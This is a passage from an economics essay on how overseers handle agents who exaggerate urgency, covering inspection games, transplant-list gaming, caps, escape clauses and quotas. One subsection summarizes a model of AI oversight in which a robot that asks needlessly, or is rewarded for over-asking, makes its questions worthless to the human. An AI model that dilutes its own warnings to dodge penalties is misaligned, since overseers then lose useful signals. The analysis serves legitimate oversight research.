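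The overseer also has to know how much harm the delay will do, and often only the agent knows that. Suppose the bias is 0.3 and half of all emergencies worsen slowly, so that a check destroys 5 per cent of the value of acting, while the other half worsen fast, so that it destroys 30 per cent. Checking leaves her 0.042 better off per claim in the slow cases and 0.040 worse off in the fast ones. An agent who wants to avoid a check will say there is no time in either case, so she has to judge the speed from what she can see herself, such as the wind and how far away the flames are.

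### Approving now and reviewing later

The overseer can also let the action start and investigate while it runs. This avoids delaying the response to a real emergency, and she stops the action if she finds it needless, but she cannot undo the harm it has already done.

Let h be the share of a needless action's harm that has happened before she stops it. At a bias of 0.3, true claims add 0.114 per claim to her payoff and exaggerations subtract 0.064 × h, provided that the review itself doesn't reduce her payoff and stopping an action does no damage of its own. She gets 0.05 if h is 1, the same as by upholding blindly, and more if h is lower.

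Whether provisional approval also beats checking first depends on which kind of harm is worse. If a prior check would destroy 10 per cent of the value of urgent action, she should approve provisionally as long as h is below two thirds. If it would destroy 5 per cent, h has to be below about one third. At 20 per cent, she should never check first. A road closure suits provisional approval because the police can reopen the road within minutes, and most of the harm of a needless closure comes in the hours that follow. Provisional approval would not have suited the demolition of Surocco's house, because the explosion did all the harm at once.

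Provisional approval can be useful even when the overseer doesn't believe the agent. At a bias of 0.5, she would refuse every unchecked claim. If she approves provisionally, she gains 0.08 per case from the real emergencies and loses 0.125 × h from the rest, so she has a net gain when h is below 0.64. With h at one half, she gains about 0.018 per case. In the earlier example where half of an action's effects remained after a reversal, she lost about 0.02 because she reversed every action without checking which were justified.

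The arrangement does nothing to discourage exaggeration, though, because an agent she catches still keeps part of what he wanted. It also relies on her carrying out the review, and she may well decide not to when most of the harm is already done and a review can save very little.

### Waiting for the agent to say "now"

So far the overseer has waited in order to check, but she may also wait because the right moment has not come, and rely on the agent to tell her when it does. Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko (2016), in *Timing Decisions in Organizations*, study this problem in a firm that has to decide when to invest. In one of their examples, an oil company's top management and regional manager can both see the price of oil, but only the regional manager knows how much the well contains. He can recommend drilling at any time, and top management, which has made no commitments in advance, decides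 whether to follow his recommendation.

How much the agent can tell the overseer depends mainly on whether he wants to drill too late or too early. An invented example with simpler mathematics shows why. Suppose the best moment to evacuate a valley falls somewhere in the next ten days, with every moment equally likely. The agent knows when that moment is, but the overseer doesn't. Her loss is the square of the number of days by which she misses it.

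In the first case, the agent always wants to evacuate two days later than she does, perhaps because he has to organise the buses. If the best moment is day 3, he says "now" on day 5. She then realises that she should have acted two days ago, but the best she can still do is to act at once. Since she will follow him, he has no reason to speak at any other time. She also learns from his silence. If he has not spoken by day 7, she knows that the best moment was not before day 5. If he is still silent on day 8, the best moment must lie between day 6 and day 10, and she does better to evacuate immediately than to wait for him to speak two days late.

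An agent who wants to evacuate two days early cannot be as frank. If he said "now" on day 1 when the best moment was day 3, the overseer would work out the true date and wait until then. This is Crawford and Sobel's problem again, and by their formula he can tell her only whether the best moment falls in the first nine days or on the last day. She evacuates on day 4.5 in the first case and day 9.5 in the second.

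| What the overseer does | Her average loss, agent two days late | Her average loss, agent two days early |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the agent and acts on day 5 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Keeps the decision and listens | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Hands him the decision at the start | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Hands it over on day 2 | 4.0 | 2.9 |

The early agent does less damage when he makes the decision himself than when he advises the overseer, because he at least uses what he knows. The overseer does better still if she hands him the decision on day 2, when he can no longer act on the first two days. She gains nothing by handing the decision to the late agent.

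Grenadier and colleagues prove corresponding results for the investment problem. When the agent favours late action, the principal does as well by listening to him as by committing in advance to the best possible rule. If the project may be arbitrarily poor and his bias is not extreme, he reveals everything he knows, though always later than she would like. If even the worst project has some value, she eventually stops waiting for him, as on day 8 above. In one numerical example, she wants to invest once the project is worth about 1.9 times what it costs, while he prefers to wait until it is worth about 2.4 times. She follows his timing for most projects, but the poorest ones all start at the same point, when she stops waiting.

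When the agent favours early action, he conveys only part of what he knows, and months of conversation achieve no more than a single report at the start. If his bias is small, the overseer does better to hand him the decision permanently than to listen to his advice. If she can also choose when to hand it over, delegating gives her as good a result as any rule could. The same holds if he values the project as she does but is less patient.

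Someone who exaggerates urgency is an early agent, which is the harder case. When a fire chief known for waiting too long finally asks for an evacuation, the overseer should approve it immediately. If he is known for raising the alarm too early, she may answer "not yet", and because she has that option, she learns less from him. If she could only say yes or no, once, she would follow him as long as his bias was moderate.

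In some emergencies the agent controls the evidence as well as the advice. Urgun and Whitmeyer (2026), in *Best Garbling is No Garbling*, consider an agent who gathers evidence in public, can blur it, and decides when to stop and ask for a decision. Each further day of waiting hurts him at least as much as the last. Under their conditions, including that he does not know in advance what the evidence will show, he gains nothing by blurring it and persuades only by choosing when to stop. Suppose the overseer thinks an emergency is 30 per cent likely and will act at 50 per cent. If the agent stops as soon as her belief reaches 50 per cent and gives up if it falls to 10, he gets his way half the time, even though all the evidence she sees is genuine. Her belief when she acts is accurate, since half of the cases she approves are real emergencies. But she never sees the next day's evidence, which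 might have changed her mind.

### Why some exaggeration survives random checks

An overseer does not need to check every claim. If the agent has something to lose when she catches him exaggerating, a few checks may be enough, but she has to decide which claims to check. Game theorists call this an inspection game. In equilibrium, both sides usually act unpredictably, because each would exploit any pattern in the other's behavior. For example, if she checked only claims made at night, he would exaggerate during the day.

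Suppose again that 20 of 100 cases are real emergencies. The overseer gains 1 by upholding a true claim of emergency and loses 1 by upholding a false one. A check always reveals the truth, but it reduces the value of acting on a real emergency by 20 per cent. The agent gains 1 from a false claim that the overseer upholds and loses 4 from one that the overseer catches.

If he never exaggerated, checks would only delay real emergencies, so she wouldn't make any. But if she never checked, he would claim urgency every time. In equilibrium, both randomize. He makes 4 false claims for every 20 true ones, because at that rate the harm that checks prevent (4 × 1) equals the harm they cause (20 × 0.2). She checks one claim in five, so on average he gains nothing from a false claim, with a four-in-five chance of gaining 1 and a one-in-five chance of losing 4.

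| Share of an emergency's value that a check destroys | False claims for every 20 true ones | Overseer's gain per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 19 |
| 20% | 4 | 16 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 |
| 100% | 20 | 0 |

How much exaggeration remains depends on how much harm delay does, not on the agent's penalty. If the penalty were 9 instead of 4, the overseer would check one claim in ten instead of one in five, so the agent would be as tempted as before and would still make 4 false claims. To reduce exaggeration, she needs a faster check. By the same reasoning, exaggeration should be worst where emergencies are most pressing.

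The overseer would do better if she could commit in advance to checking slightly more than one claim in five. The agent would then stop exaggerating, and the delays would reduce her payoff by only about 0.8, leaving her with 19.2 instead of 16. But once every claim is true, each check delays the response to a real emergency for no benefit, so an overseer who is free to skip the checks will skip them.

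An overseer sometimes prefers to commit to not checking. *Do Actions Speak Louder than Words?* (Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff, 2014) examines two decision makers who act in turn. The first knows the state of the world, acts on it and sends a message. The second can inspect that action, pay a little to discover the state itself, or commit beforehand to hearing only the message. She never pays to discover the state. If the first expected her to, he would do what suited him, and she could work out the state from his action for free.

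However, the agent acts differently when he expects the overseer to inspect his action. Suppose a departing fire chief always wants three more engines in service than his successor does, both this year and next. If she will not look at what he did, he runs three more than she would like. If she will treat his number as a sign of the danger, he has a reason to raise it further, and under the paper's loss functions he runs six too many. She can then subtract six and learn the danger exactly. But losses grow with the square of the error, so her loss from his excess is 36 instead of 9, and knowing the danger exactly may not reduce her loss next year by the extra 27. If her own guess would typically be wrong by four engines, the reduction is at most 16.

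Anderlini and colleagues find that when one side wants more of everything, a successor's commitment to ignore her predecessor's actions can benefit both of them. They think this situation is common in politics, but note that politicians can rarely promise not to investigate their predecessors. In firms, they argue, each manager tends to want more only while he is in charge. He doesn't want to make his successor spend more, so the prospect of inspection restrains him, and she should inspect his actions.

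### An AI agent that asks every time

Software agents now face a version of this problem when they decide whether to interrupt their supervisors. In Tong (2026), *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, an AI agent proposes an action and either carries it out or asks a human first. If it asks, the human can trust the proposal or step in. The AI knows whether the proposal is dangerous, while the human knows how much she would mind the consequences.

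In the paper's example, a warehouse robot plans to lift an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors can detect whether the shelf bracket is sound, but the operator cannot tell by looking. A fast lift is worth 430 to her on average if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is damaged, which happens 30 per cent of the time. Going by these odds alone, she expects to gain 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would let the robot proceed.

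If the robot asks only when the bracket is damaged, and the operator knows this, she can infer the danger from the question and stops the lift. Asking costs 100, and the robot puts the chance that she minds falling stock at one half. This policy is still worth 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per proposal. If she doesn't treat the question as evidence, she relies on the prior odds and lets the lift go ahead. The robot expects this and doesn't ask, and the stack falls even though the robot knew it would.

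A robot that asks every time is no better. Tong's proof shows that the overseer's belief is then the same after the question as before it, 30 per cent, so she has been interrupted without learning anything.

Between these extremes, needless questions reduce the value of the needed ones and eventually eliminate it. Suppose 30 of 100 proposed lifts are dangerous, and the robot asks about all 30 and some of the 70 safe ones. An operator who minds accidents gains 840 for each dangerous lift she stops and loses 430 for each safe one. She should stop every lift the robot asks about if no more than 58 of them are safe. If 59 or more are safe, she should allow them all, including the 30 that will bring down the stack.

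Tong's robot has no motive to do this, because it shares the operator's aims. Applying the result to exaggeration therefore means adding a motive. For example, an AI's developer might penalise it for accidents but not for interruptions. The AI would then be in the same position as the banks that report every transaction to avoid a fine.

Tong also considers how a supervisor who ignores questions might come to heed them. She can learn from accidents, since stock falls in nine out of ten lifts with a damaged bracket and never with a sound one. Or the robot can ask even though she will ignore the first question, so that she takes the next one seriously. One accident still happens this way, and the approach works only if the robot has saved its questions for real dangers. All of this is theory, which Tong did not test on people or working systems.

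### When a sharper test makes things worse

Better information about a case does not always help the overseer, even when it causes no delay. Si and Zhou (2026), in *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling*, describe how this can happen when the agent can influence the evidence. Their agents want approval and make an effort to obtain it, as applicants do when they prepare for an examination. The principal sees a score that reflects this effort plus random error, and effort is easier for those she would want to approve. In the case of urgency, the effort might be assembling a file, which is easier when the emergency is real.

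A more accurate test helps her directly, because fewer weak applicants pass by luck and fewer strong ones fail. It also makes preparing less risky for applicants. An applicant slightly below her requirements may not prepare for an erratic test that he could easily fail anyway, but he will prepare if the test reliably passes everyone who does.

In one of the paper's examples, applicants' quality is uniformly distributed between 5 and 15. The principal's gain from approving an applicant is his quality minus 11, so she would gain an average of 0.80 per applicant if she could see quality directly. The table gives solutions to the paper's equilibrium conditions for this example, using one of the two kinds of random error the paper considers.

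| Typical error in the score | Applicants make an effort if their quality is above | Principal's gain per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 10.5 | 0.45 |
| 3.6 | 9.75 | 0.46 |
| 3.0 | 9.0 | 0.44 |
| 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.33 |
| almost none | 7.8 | 0.28 |

With an almost perfect test, she approves nearly everyone whose quality is above 7.8. She would have rejected about 45 per cent of them if she had known their quality. She would be better off with a test whose typical error is 3.6.

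She could avoid this by demanding more effort, but only if she fixed the standard beforehand. With an almost perfect test and a standard worth meeting only for applicants above 11, she would get close to the full 0.80. If she hasn't fixed the standard, then once the scores are in, everyone who prepared has much the same score and as a group they are worth approving, so she will relent, and applicants foresee this. Si and Zhou show that greater precision always helps her if she can commit to a standard. If she cannot, and also chooses the test in private, she will pick the most precise one available and end up worse off.

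The result has limits that matter for urgency, the first being that it applies only to tests that are already good. A sharper test still helps when the evidence is rough, as it is in most emergencies. The result also depends on the decision being all or nothing. Si and Zhou give an example in which the agent's reward rises smoothly with his apparent quality, and more precision always makes the signals more informative. The score also measures effort, which a weak applicant can supply. A check that measures urgency itself, like the one in the running example, does not have this flaw.

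### Doctors who certify urgency

Transplant waiting lists provide some of the clearest field evidence on these questions. Livers are scarce, the sickest patients are supposed to come first, and for years a patient's place on the list depended partly on how their own doctors treated them. Nobody can approve a transplant provisionally, because the liver cannot go to another patient afterward, although the hospital may be punished after a later review.

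Before 1 March 2002, American patients waiting for a liver ranked ahead of all others if they were in intensive care, however ill they were. A transplant centre could therefore move patients up the list by admitting them to intensive care. After that date, intensive care no longer counted, and the rules ranked patients by MELD, a score computed from three blood tests that predicts how likely a patient is to die without a transplant. Snyder (2010), in *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market*, compared the year before the change with the year after, using records of almost every liver transplant in the country.

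The share of transplant patients who came from intensive care fell abruptly, from 24.4 per cent of 5,221 (about 1,270 patients) to 13.4 per cent of 5,368 (about 720). But patients were slightly sicker at transplant than before, with an average score of 20.0 instead of 18.3, so one would have expected more of them to come from intensive care.

Livers go first to centres in the area where the donor died. Of the 50 areas, 23 had a single centre and the others had between two and six. A centre with local rivals had more to gain from moving its patients up, and the change was largest in areas with more than one centre.

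| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Transplant patients from intensive care, one centre in the area | 13.8% | 10.4% |
| Transplant patients from intensive care, several centres | 26.8% | 14.1% |
| Average score of the intensive-care patients, one centre | 29.4 | 30.7 |
| Average score of the intensive-care patients, several centres | 26.0 | 31.3 |

Before the reform, centres with rivals put healthier patients in intensive care than centres without rivals did. This difference disappeared afterwards. Snyder estimates that each additional centre in an area was associated with a further fall of about 3.6 percentage points in the share from intensive care. The estimate changed little when he controlled for separate trends in each area, the number of transplants and the scarcity of livers.

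Part of this could be innocent, since areas with several centres may have had sicker patients, or large hospitals that used intensive care more freely for everybody. But neither would explain why the practice changed so suddenly when it stopped affecting the list. Doctors may also have had honest doubts about borderline patients and let the rules settle them, which is closer to bias than to fraud. The three blood tests do not capture every reason for intensive care, so a patient with a low score may still have needed it. The records show that centres responded to the incentive, but not which of the roughly 550 missing admissions were exaggerations.

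The evidence was clearer in one case. According to press reports that Snyder cites, some patients whom the University of Illinois had listed as being in intensive care spent weekends at home. One performed as a clown at a blood drive, and another was having dinner in a restaurant when he heard that a liver had been found. The university was competing with other centres in Chicago, and eventually paid a $2 million fine.

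Snyder found no sign that this sent livers to the wrong people. After the reform, transplant patients' average sickness did not rise more where centres competed, as it should have if centres had been pushing healthy patients past sick ones. Each centre seems to have used intensive care for its sickest patients, and because its rivals did the same, the order of the list hardly changed. The result was many unnecessary days in intensive care, but a centre that refused to join in would have lost livers for its own patients. In the models with a single agent, an overseer can learn to discount his claims. When several agents compete for the same resource and exaggerate about equally, their exaggerations largely cancel out, so she has less discounting to do.

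There was a similar pattern in heart transplants. Snyder describes a 2004 study by Scanlon and colleagues, which examined a 1999 reform that made it harder to move patients to the top of the heart list. In the three years before the reform, patients in areas with more transplant centres were more likely to be in the most urgent category when they received a transplant. After the reform, that association disappeared. The study used totals for each area rather than individual patients' records, so it could not show whether hearts had gone to the wrong people.

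The liver reform succeeded by replacing a criterion that was slow to check with blood tests, which cause no delay and are much harder to influence. To judge whether a patient belonged in intensive care, an outsider would have had to review his treatment while he waited. The new score also left out doctors' grading of the fluid in a patient's abdomen, which nobody can measure precisely without surgery. Snyder reports a widespread belief that most centres gave almost everyone a high grade, though no data exist to confirm it.

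His data end a year after the reform, too early to show whether centres later found other ways to move patients up. The blood results still come from the hospital that wants the liver. A score based on three tests will also rank some patients too low because it doesn't measure what puts them in danger, and any exception for them again depends on a doctor's word.

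## Limits, escape clauses and quotas fixed in advance

Several overseers in earlier sections would have gained by making a promise that they would later have had no reason to keep. One wanted to reverse three quarters of an agent's claims and another wanted to check slightly more than one claim in five, but each would have become more lenient as soon as the agent behaved well. An overseer who can bind herself could also set rules in advance that limit the size of the agent's response, require proof beyond a certain point, or cap how often he may claim urgency.

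### Advice, delegation and a cap

Holmström showed that an overseer who can commit but cannot pay the agent does best to fix a set of permitted decisions and let the agent choose among them. To measure the benefit, we can return to Crawford and Sobel's example with a bias of 0.1, where the response can be any size and the overseer's loss is the square of the difference between the response and the urgency u.

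If she keeps the decision and listens to him, he can tell her only whether urgency is above or below 0.3. Within each interval her average loss is a twelfth of the square of its length, so her loss over all cases is

0.3 × 0.3²/12 + 0.7 × 0.7²/12 = 0.031.

If she hands him the decision, he always chooses u + 0.1. She loses 0.1², or 0.010, each time, but the response now changes one-for-one with urgency.

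She can do slightly better by delegating with a cap, c. The cap changes only the cases in which he would have gone higher, where u is above c − 0.1. Since all of these cases get the response c, the best cap equals their average urgency:

c = (c − 0.1 + 1)/2, which gives c = 0.9.

She still loses 0.01 in the 80 per cent of cases where urgency u is below 0.8. In the other 20 per cent, the response is 0.9 and u lies between 0.8 and 1, so her average loss is only 0.0033. Her overall average loss is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.0033, or 0.0087.

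Melumad and Shibano solved this problem in 1991. Kolotilin, Li and Li (2012) report in *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal* that the best permitted set runs from b to 1 − b. The lower limit never matters here, because the agent never wants a response below b.

| Bias b | Loss if she listens and decides | Loss if he decides freely | Loss if he decides under a cap of 1 − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.0087 |
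| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

Free delegation beats advice until the bias reaches about 0.29, where the loss from delegating, b², equals the 0.083 she would lose by ignoring him. His advice already conveys nothing once the bias reaches 0.25. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) found more generally that a principal prefers delegating to communicating as long as the conflict of interest is not too large compared with her uncertainty about the situation.

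A cap extends the range of biases over which delegation is useful. At a bias of 0.4, free delegation is almost twice as bad as ignoring the agent, but delegation under a cap of 0.6 is still slightly better than ignoring him. At a bias of 0.5, the cap falls to 0.5, which is the response the overseer would choose without any information, so delegation is no better than ignoring him.

Dessein also found cases in which the principal does best by giving the decision to an intermediary. In the example with a bias of 0.3, she could give it to a deputy with a bias of 0.15, who listens to the agent before deciding. The agent gives the deputy some information because their interests are closer than the agent's and the principal's. Her loss is then 0.066, which is lower than if she decided alone or delegated freely to the agent, but higher than with the cap.

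### Keeping a veto

An overseer may want to delegate but keep a veto. Dessein found that keeping the veto usually makes the overseer worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

In the example, the agent has a bias of 0.1. Suppose he proposes a response and the overseer can either accept it or do nothing, which is a response of 0. If he always proposed u + 0.1, where u is the urgency, she could work out u from his proposal. When u was 0.05, he would propose 0.15, and she would reject it because 0 is closer than 0.15 to the urgency. So he has a reason to make mild cases look worse than they are.

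In the simplest equilibrium, the agent lets cases with urgency u below 0.1 go, proposes 0.4 for those between 0.1 and 0.3, and proposes u + 0.1 above that. The average urgency behind a proposal of 0.4 is 0.2, halfway between 0 and 0.4, so the overseer is willing to accept it. Her average loss is 0.016, compared with 0.010 if she had no veto. A case with urgency just above 0.1 gets a response of 0.4, although the agent wanted only 0.2. Other equilibria are less harmful, but they too depend on what she infers from proposals he never makes.

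A veto protects the overseer when the agent's bias is large. If rejection leads to a response of 0.5, she can limit her loss to 0.083 by rejecting everything, whereas delegating freely to an agent with a bias of 0.5 would give her a loss of 0.25. A veto also protects her against a large bias when she can only uphold or reverse, as in the running example. With a bias of 0.2 she upholds every claim anyway, so the veto changes nothing, but with a bias of 0.5 it reduces her loss by 0.045 per case.

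Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, gives another reason to keep a veto. It may lead the agent to drop poor proposals he would have carried out if the decision were his. When such proposals are common enough, a veto works better than delegation, however close the two parties' interests are. Similarly, earlier in the running example, an agent who disliked reversals kept his weakest claims to himself.

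### Removing options instead of promising restraint

Delegation requires the overseer to leave the agent's choice alone, which may be hard. In the example with a bias of 0.1, an agent who picks 0.6 has revealed that urgency is 0.5. The overseer would then like to change the response to 0.5, and an agent who expects that will pick a number above 0.6. The result is vague advice again, with a loss of 0.031.

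Kolotilin and colleagues study an overseer who cannot promise to follow the agent's recommendation but can rule out some responses beforehand. A factory owner does this when she buys an assembly line that cannot make certain products. A city could do it by equipping its fire service for a few standard responses and nothing in between.

By their formulas, the best choice at a bias of 0.1 is to keep five responses: 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The agent recommends whichever is closest to what he wants. He recommends 0.3, for example, when urgency is between 0.1 and 0.3. The overseer then expects urgency of 0.2, which is as far from 0.1 as from 0.3, so she has no reason to overrule him. Her average loss is 0.011. She gets most of the benefit of delegation without promising to respect his judgement.

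Adding more responses would not necessarily help, because when responses are closely spaced, the overseer is tempted to choose the one just below the agent's recommendation. Under delegation with full commitment, by contrast, adding responses inside the permitted range never hurts. Restricting the set of responses also works only if the missing ones are truly unavailable. If a fire service could improvise a response of 0.2 by sending half a crew, the overseer would want to use it whenever the agent recommended 0.3.

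Removing an option can also make a later penalty believable. In Liu's *Constraining to Motivate*, an official can keep the status quo, make a moderate change or make a radical one. The official first decides whether to put effort into finding out which is right. Some officials always prefer to do nothing, so doing nothing looks bad. When investigating takes enough effort, all officials choose the moderate change without investigating, and the overseer has no reason to replace any of them.

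If the overseer rules out the status quo, officials who dislike change choose the moderate option instead. She then has good reason to suspect and replace anyone who picks it. An official who shares her aims may therefore investigate, because a safe guess no longer protects him. But the old equilibrium, in which nobody investigates, can also survive. In evacuations, a rule against doing nothing might lead officials to examine the danger more closely, but an official who correctly ordered a partial evacuation could lose his job for seeming timid.

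### Escape clauses

A cap fails badly in the rare case that is far more urgent than usual, so rules often let the agent exceed it if he can prove he needs to. Halac and Yared (2020), in *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification*, call this a threshold with an escape clause. The agent chooses freely up to the threshold. If he wants more, he must request verification, and if it confirms that his case is serious enough, he gets the response the overseer would have chosen.

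*Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) gives several examples of limits with escape clauses. Division managers have a spending limit but can ask headquarters for more if they document the project. Germany's fiscal rule has a clause for natural disasters and unusual emergencies that are outside the government's control and seriously affect its finances. Parliament must approve its use, along with a plan for paying down the extra debt. Before 2010 the clause covered any "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium", a condition much easier to claim. Even the newer wording leaves room for judgement, and Halac and Yared (2014) note that fiscal constitutions cannot prescribe a policy for every shock.

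An escape clause can help even when a cap is useless. Take the agent with a bias of 0.5, and suppose each verification adds 0.04 to the overseer's loss. Her best rule allows any response up to 0.2 without verification and verifies anything higher. Every agent wants at least 0.5, so those who don't request verification all choose 0.2. Those with urgency above 0.4 request it and get exactly the right response. At an urgency of 0.4, the unverified response is too low by 0.2, which gives her a loss of 0.04, the same as the loss from verifying.

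Her average loss is 0.0053 from the unverified cases and 0.024 from the checks, or 0.029 in total. With no verification it would be 0.083. The rule also has to penalise an agent whose check reveals urgency below 0.4, for example by giving him no response. Otherwise an agent with urgency 0.35 would request a check to get a response above 0.2.

In this example, 60 per cent of cases go to verification, far more than one would expect of an escape clause. The share is so high because extreme urgency is as common as mild urgency.

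Checking the most urgent cases lets the overseer respond correctly to them and prevents agents with milder cases from getting a large response by claiming the same urgency. But she should never check everyone. If she offers a small response without a check, the agents with the least urgent cases will take it, so she does not need to check them.

### When verification is expensive

Halac and Yared prove that this form of rule is best when a check costs little enough, provided that checking is worthwhile at all. In the example, their proof covers any check that costs less than b³/3, which is 0.042 at a bias of 0.5 but only 0.0003 at a bias of 0.1. The condition arises because an overseer who checked some cases but not more urgent ones would let agents avoid the check by exaggerating further. To deter this, she would have to make the unchecked responses too large, which loses her at least b³/3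 on average in those cases. If a check costs less than that, she does better to check the urgent cases too.

At a higher cost, an overseer with full commitment may prefer to check only the middle. With a bias of 0.1, suppose a check costs 0.012, slightly more than the 0.010 she loses when the agent decides freely. An escape clause at the top then isn't worth having. But consider this rule:

- the agent may choose any response up to 0.3, or any from 0.7 to 0.9, without a check;
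- anything between 0.3 and 0.7 requires verification, which agents request when urgency is between 0.4 and 0.6.

An agent with urgency of 0.35 wants a response of 0.45. Without a check he can have 0.3 or 0.7, and 0.3 is closer. The gap between 0.3 and 0.7 therefore holds down responses below it, as a cap would, and the overseer does not have to check cases above it. Her average loss is 0.0081, compared with 0.0087 under a simple cap.

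The rule works only if the overseer keeps some strange promises. An agent with an urgency of 0.55 could take a response of 0.7 without a check, so she must give him 0.6 to make him accept one, even though she has just learned that 0.55 is right. She must also penalise an agent with an urgency of 0.35 if he asks for a check, although both of them would prefer a response of 0.35 to the 0.3 he gets without one.

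Halac and Yared therefore consider an overseer who can revise the permitted responses after each request and check. She always gives a verified agent the response she thinks is right, so rules that check only the middle range of cases no longer work. The ordinary escape clause is then best if verification is worthwhile. They still assume that she must carry out a check whenever the agent asks for one.

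Their model also makes every check equally burdensome, which fits emergencies poorly. When checking takes time, the delay does the most harm in the most urgent cases, which are the ones an escape clause sends to be checked. A spending limit that parliament can lift within a week may work well for a recession but not for a flood.

### Clauses that limit their own use

Trade agreements have a similar arrangement. In *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*, Beshkar and Bond (2017) describe how World Trade Organization members may set any tariff below a negotiated cap but must have their circumstances verified to exceed it.

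If verification is unreliable, an agreement can instead make a government give something up when it uses the escape clause. Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger studied trade safeguards of this kind in 2005. In their model, each government privately knows how much pressure it faces from domestic industries. Using the safeguard now limits its use later, so a government that expects worse pressure in future has a reason to wait.

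In the running example, suppose an agent with a bias of 0.5 faces two cases in turn and may claim urgency only once, and the overseer promises to uphold that claim. If he saves the claim for the second case, he will use it whenever urgency u is above 0.1, which is worth 0.405 to him on average. He therefore claims urgency in the first case only if doing so is worth more than 0.405, which means u must be above 0.505. The overseer gains 0.026 per case, whereas she would gain nothing from this agent without the limit.

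The limit restrains him only while he has a future case to save the claim for. In the second case, he claims urgency as freely as he would without a limit. The average urgency behind those claims is 0.55, below her cutoff of 0.6, so she would like to break her promise and refuse them. If he expects her to, he has no reason to save the claim, so he uses it in the first case whenever u is above 0.1, and she refuses it there too.

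With a bias of 0.2, the same limit slightly reduces her gain, from 0.060 to 0.057 per case, because he sometimes has no claim left for a real emergency. Rationing is therefore mainly useful with agents whose claims she could not otherwise accept.

### Quotas on urgent claims

The idea works much better with many cases. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that an overseer can link separate decisions by requiring an agent's reports to match the frequencies she expects. If 40 per cent of cases are urgent on average, he must call 40 per cent of them urgent, but can choose which ones. As the number of independent cases grows, the result approaches what she would get if she knew which cases were urgent.

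Suppose an agent can see ten cases at once and may claim urgency in four. He picks the four most urgent, however biased he is, because replacing one of them with a milder case would only hurt him. If his bias is small, he may occasionally leave a claim unused. He and the overseer rank the cases the same way and disagree only about how many deserve action, and the quota sets that number.

With ten random cases, the four highest urgency values average 10/11, 9/11, 8/11 and 7/11, which add up to 3.09. The overseer gives up 0.6 for each action, or 2.4 in total, so she gains 0.69.

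| Arrangement, for an agent with a bias of 0.5 | Overseer's gain per case |
|---|---|
| No quota | 0 |
| 4 claims in 10 cases, all visible at once | 0.069 |
| 4 claims in 10 cases, arriving one at a time | 0.058 |
| 40 claims in 100 cases, all visible at once | 0.079 |
| She sees urgency herself | 0.080 |

The quota matches the number of truly urgent cases only on average. In ten cases, that number has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of about 1.5, and it is exactly 4 only a quarter of the time. On average, every ten cases produce 0.6 exaggerated claims and leave 0.6 real emergencies unclaimed. In a hundred cases, the standard deviation rises to about 4.9 but is much smaller as a share of the cases. On average, about two claims are exaggerated and two emergencies go unclaimed.

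These figures assume that cases are independent. If a dry summer makes every fire more dangerous, many urgent cases arrive in the same season, and a larger quota covering the whole summer does not average them out. An overseer who fixed the quota in a normal year would then refuse more real emergencies in the worst year than in any other.

Emergencies also arrive one at a time, so the agent must decide whether to use a claim before he knows what will come later. With a bias of 0.5, he at first claims urgency only for cases above about 0.59, close to the overseer's own cutoff. His behaviour then depends on how many claims he has left. With one claim left and five cases still to come after the current one, he stays silent about anything below 0.78, including some real emergencies. If he still has a claim in the last case, he uses it on anything above 0.1. About six times in ten, he reaches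 the last case with no claims left.

### An overseer who does not know how common urgency is

To choose the right cap or quota, the overseer has to know how often each level of urgency occurs. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where she knows the agent's bias and the possible range of urgency but nothing about the frequencies. Its goal is to find the rule with the smallest worst-case loss, so its figures are not comparable with the average losses above.

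If the overseer must choose a fixed set of permitted responses, she can do no better than one of two extremes. With a bias b of 0.5 or less, she should let the agent decide freely, and her worst-case loss is b². With a larger bias, she should fix the response at 0.5, and her worst-case loss is 0.25. A cap no longer improves on free delegation. With a bias of 0.1 and a cap of 0.9, for example, she still loses 0.01 whether urgency turns out to be 0 or 1.

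She can do better by choosing the permitted set at random. In one of the paper's examples, the bias is 0.5. With probability one third she fixes the response at 0.25, and with probability two thirds she lets the agent choose anything from 0.5 to 1. The fixed response works well when urgency is low, and the range works well when it is high. Randomizing lowers her worst-case expected loss from 0.25 to 0.1875.

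The best random rule has a default response that is always available, a gap just above it, and sometimes a range of larger responses whose limits vary at random. With a bias of 0.5, the default is about 0.41, and the agent can never choose a response between about 0.41 and 0.59. Because he can't exceed the default by a little, he leaves it only when he wants a substantially larger response. This reduces the overseer's worst expected loss to about 0.166.

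He and colleagues show that she can run the same rule as an approval process. She announces the smallest response available above the default, and the agent decides whether to apply. If he applies, a lottery determines whether he may choose from the larger range or must accept the default. The rule is still best if she knows only an upper limit on his bias.

How much the overseer gains from randomizing depends heavily on the agent's bias. At a bias of 0.5, randomizing cuts her worst loss by a third, but at 0.1 the reduction is about one part in eight thousand, so she may as well let the agent decide. Even where the gain is large, a public official would struggle to explain that a town got the smaller response because of a lottery. The simpler lesson is that an overseer who cannot say how common emergencies are should be wary of precise caps.

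### Whether she would keep the promise

A commitment is useful only if the agent believes the overseer will keep it during an emergency. The examples suggest that some commitments are much easier to keep than others.

The cap of 0.9 is easier for the overseer to keep than it looks. The agent reaches it whenever urgency is above 0.8, and urgency in those cases averages 0.9, so the cap is already the response she would choose. She has no reason to believe him when he says a case is exceptional, because he would say so every time he reached the cap. She would want to break it only if she had evidence of her own, such as smoke visible from her office. An exception based on such evidence does little to weaken the cap, but one based on his word weakens it because he will then ask every time.

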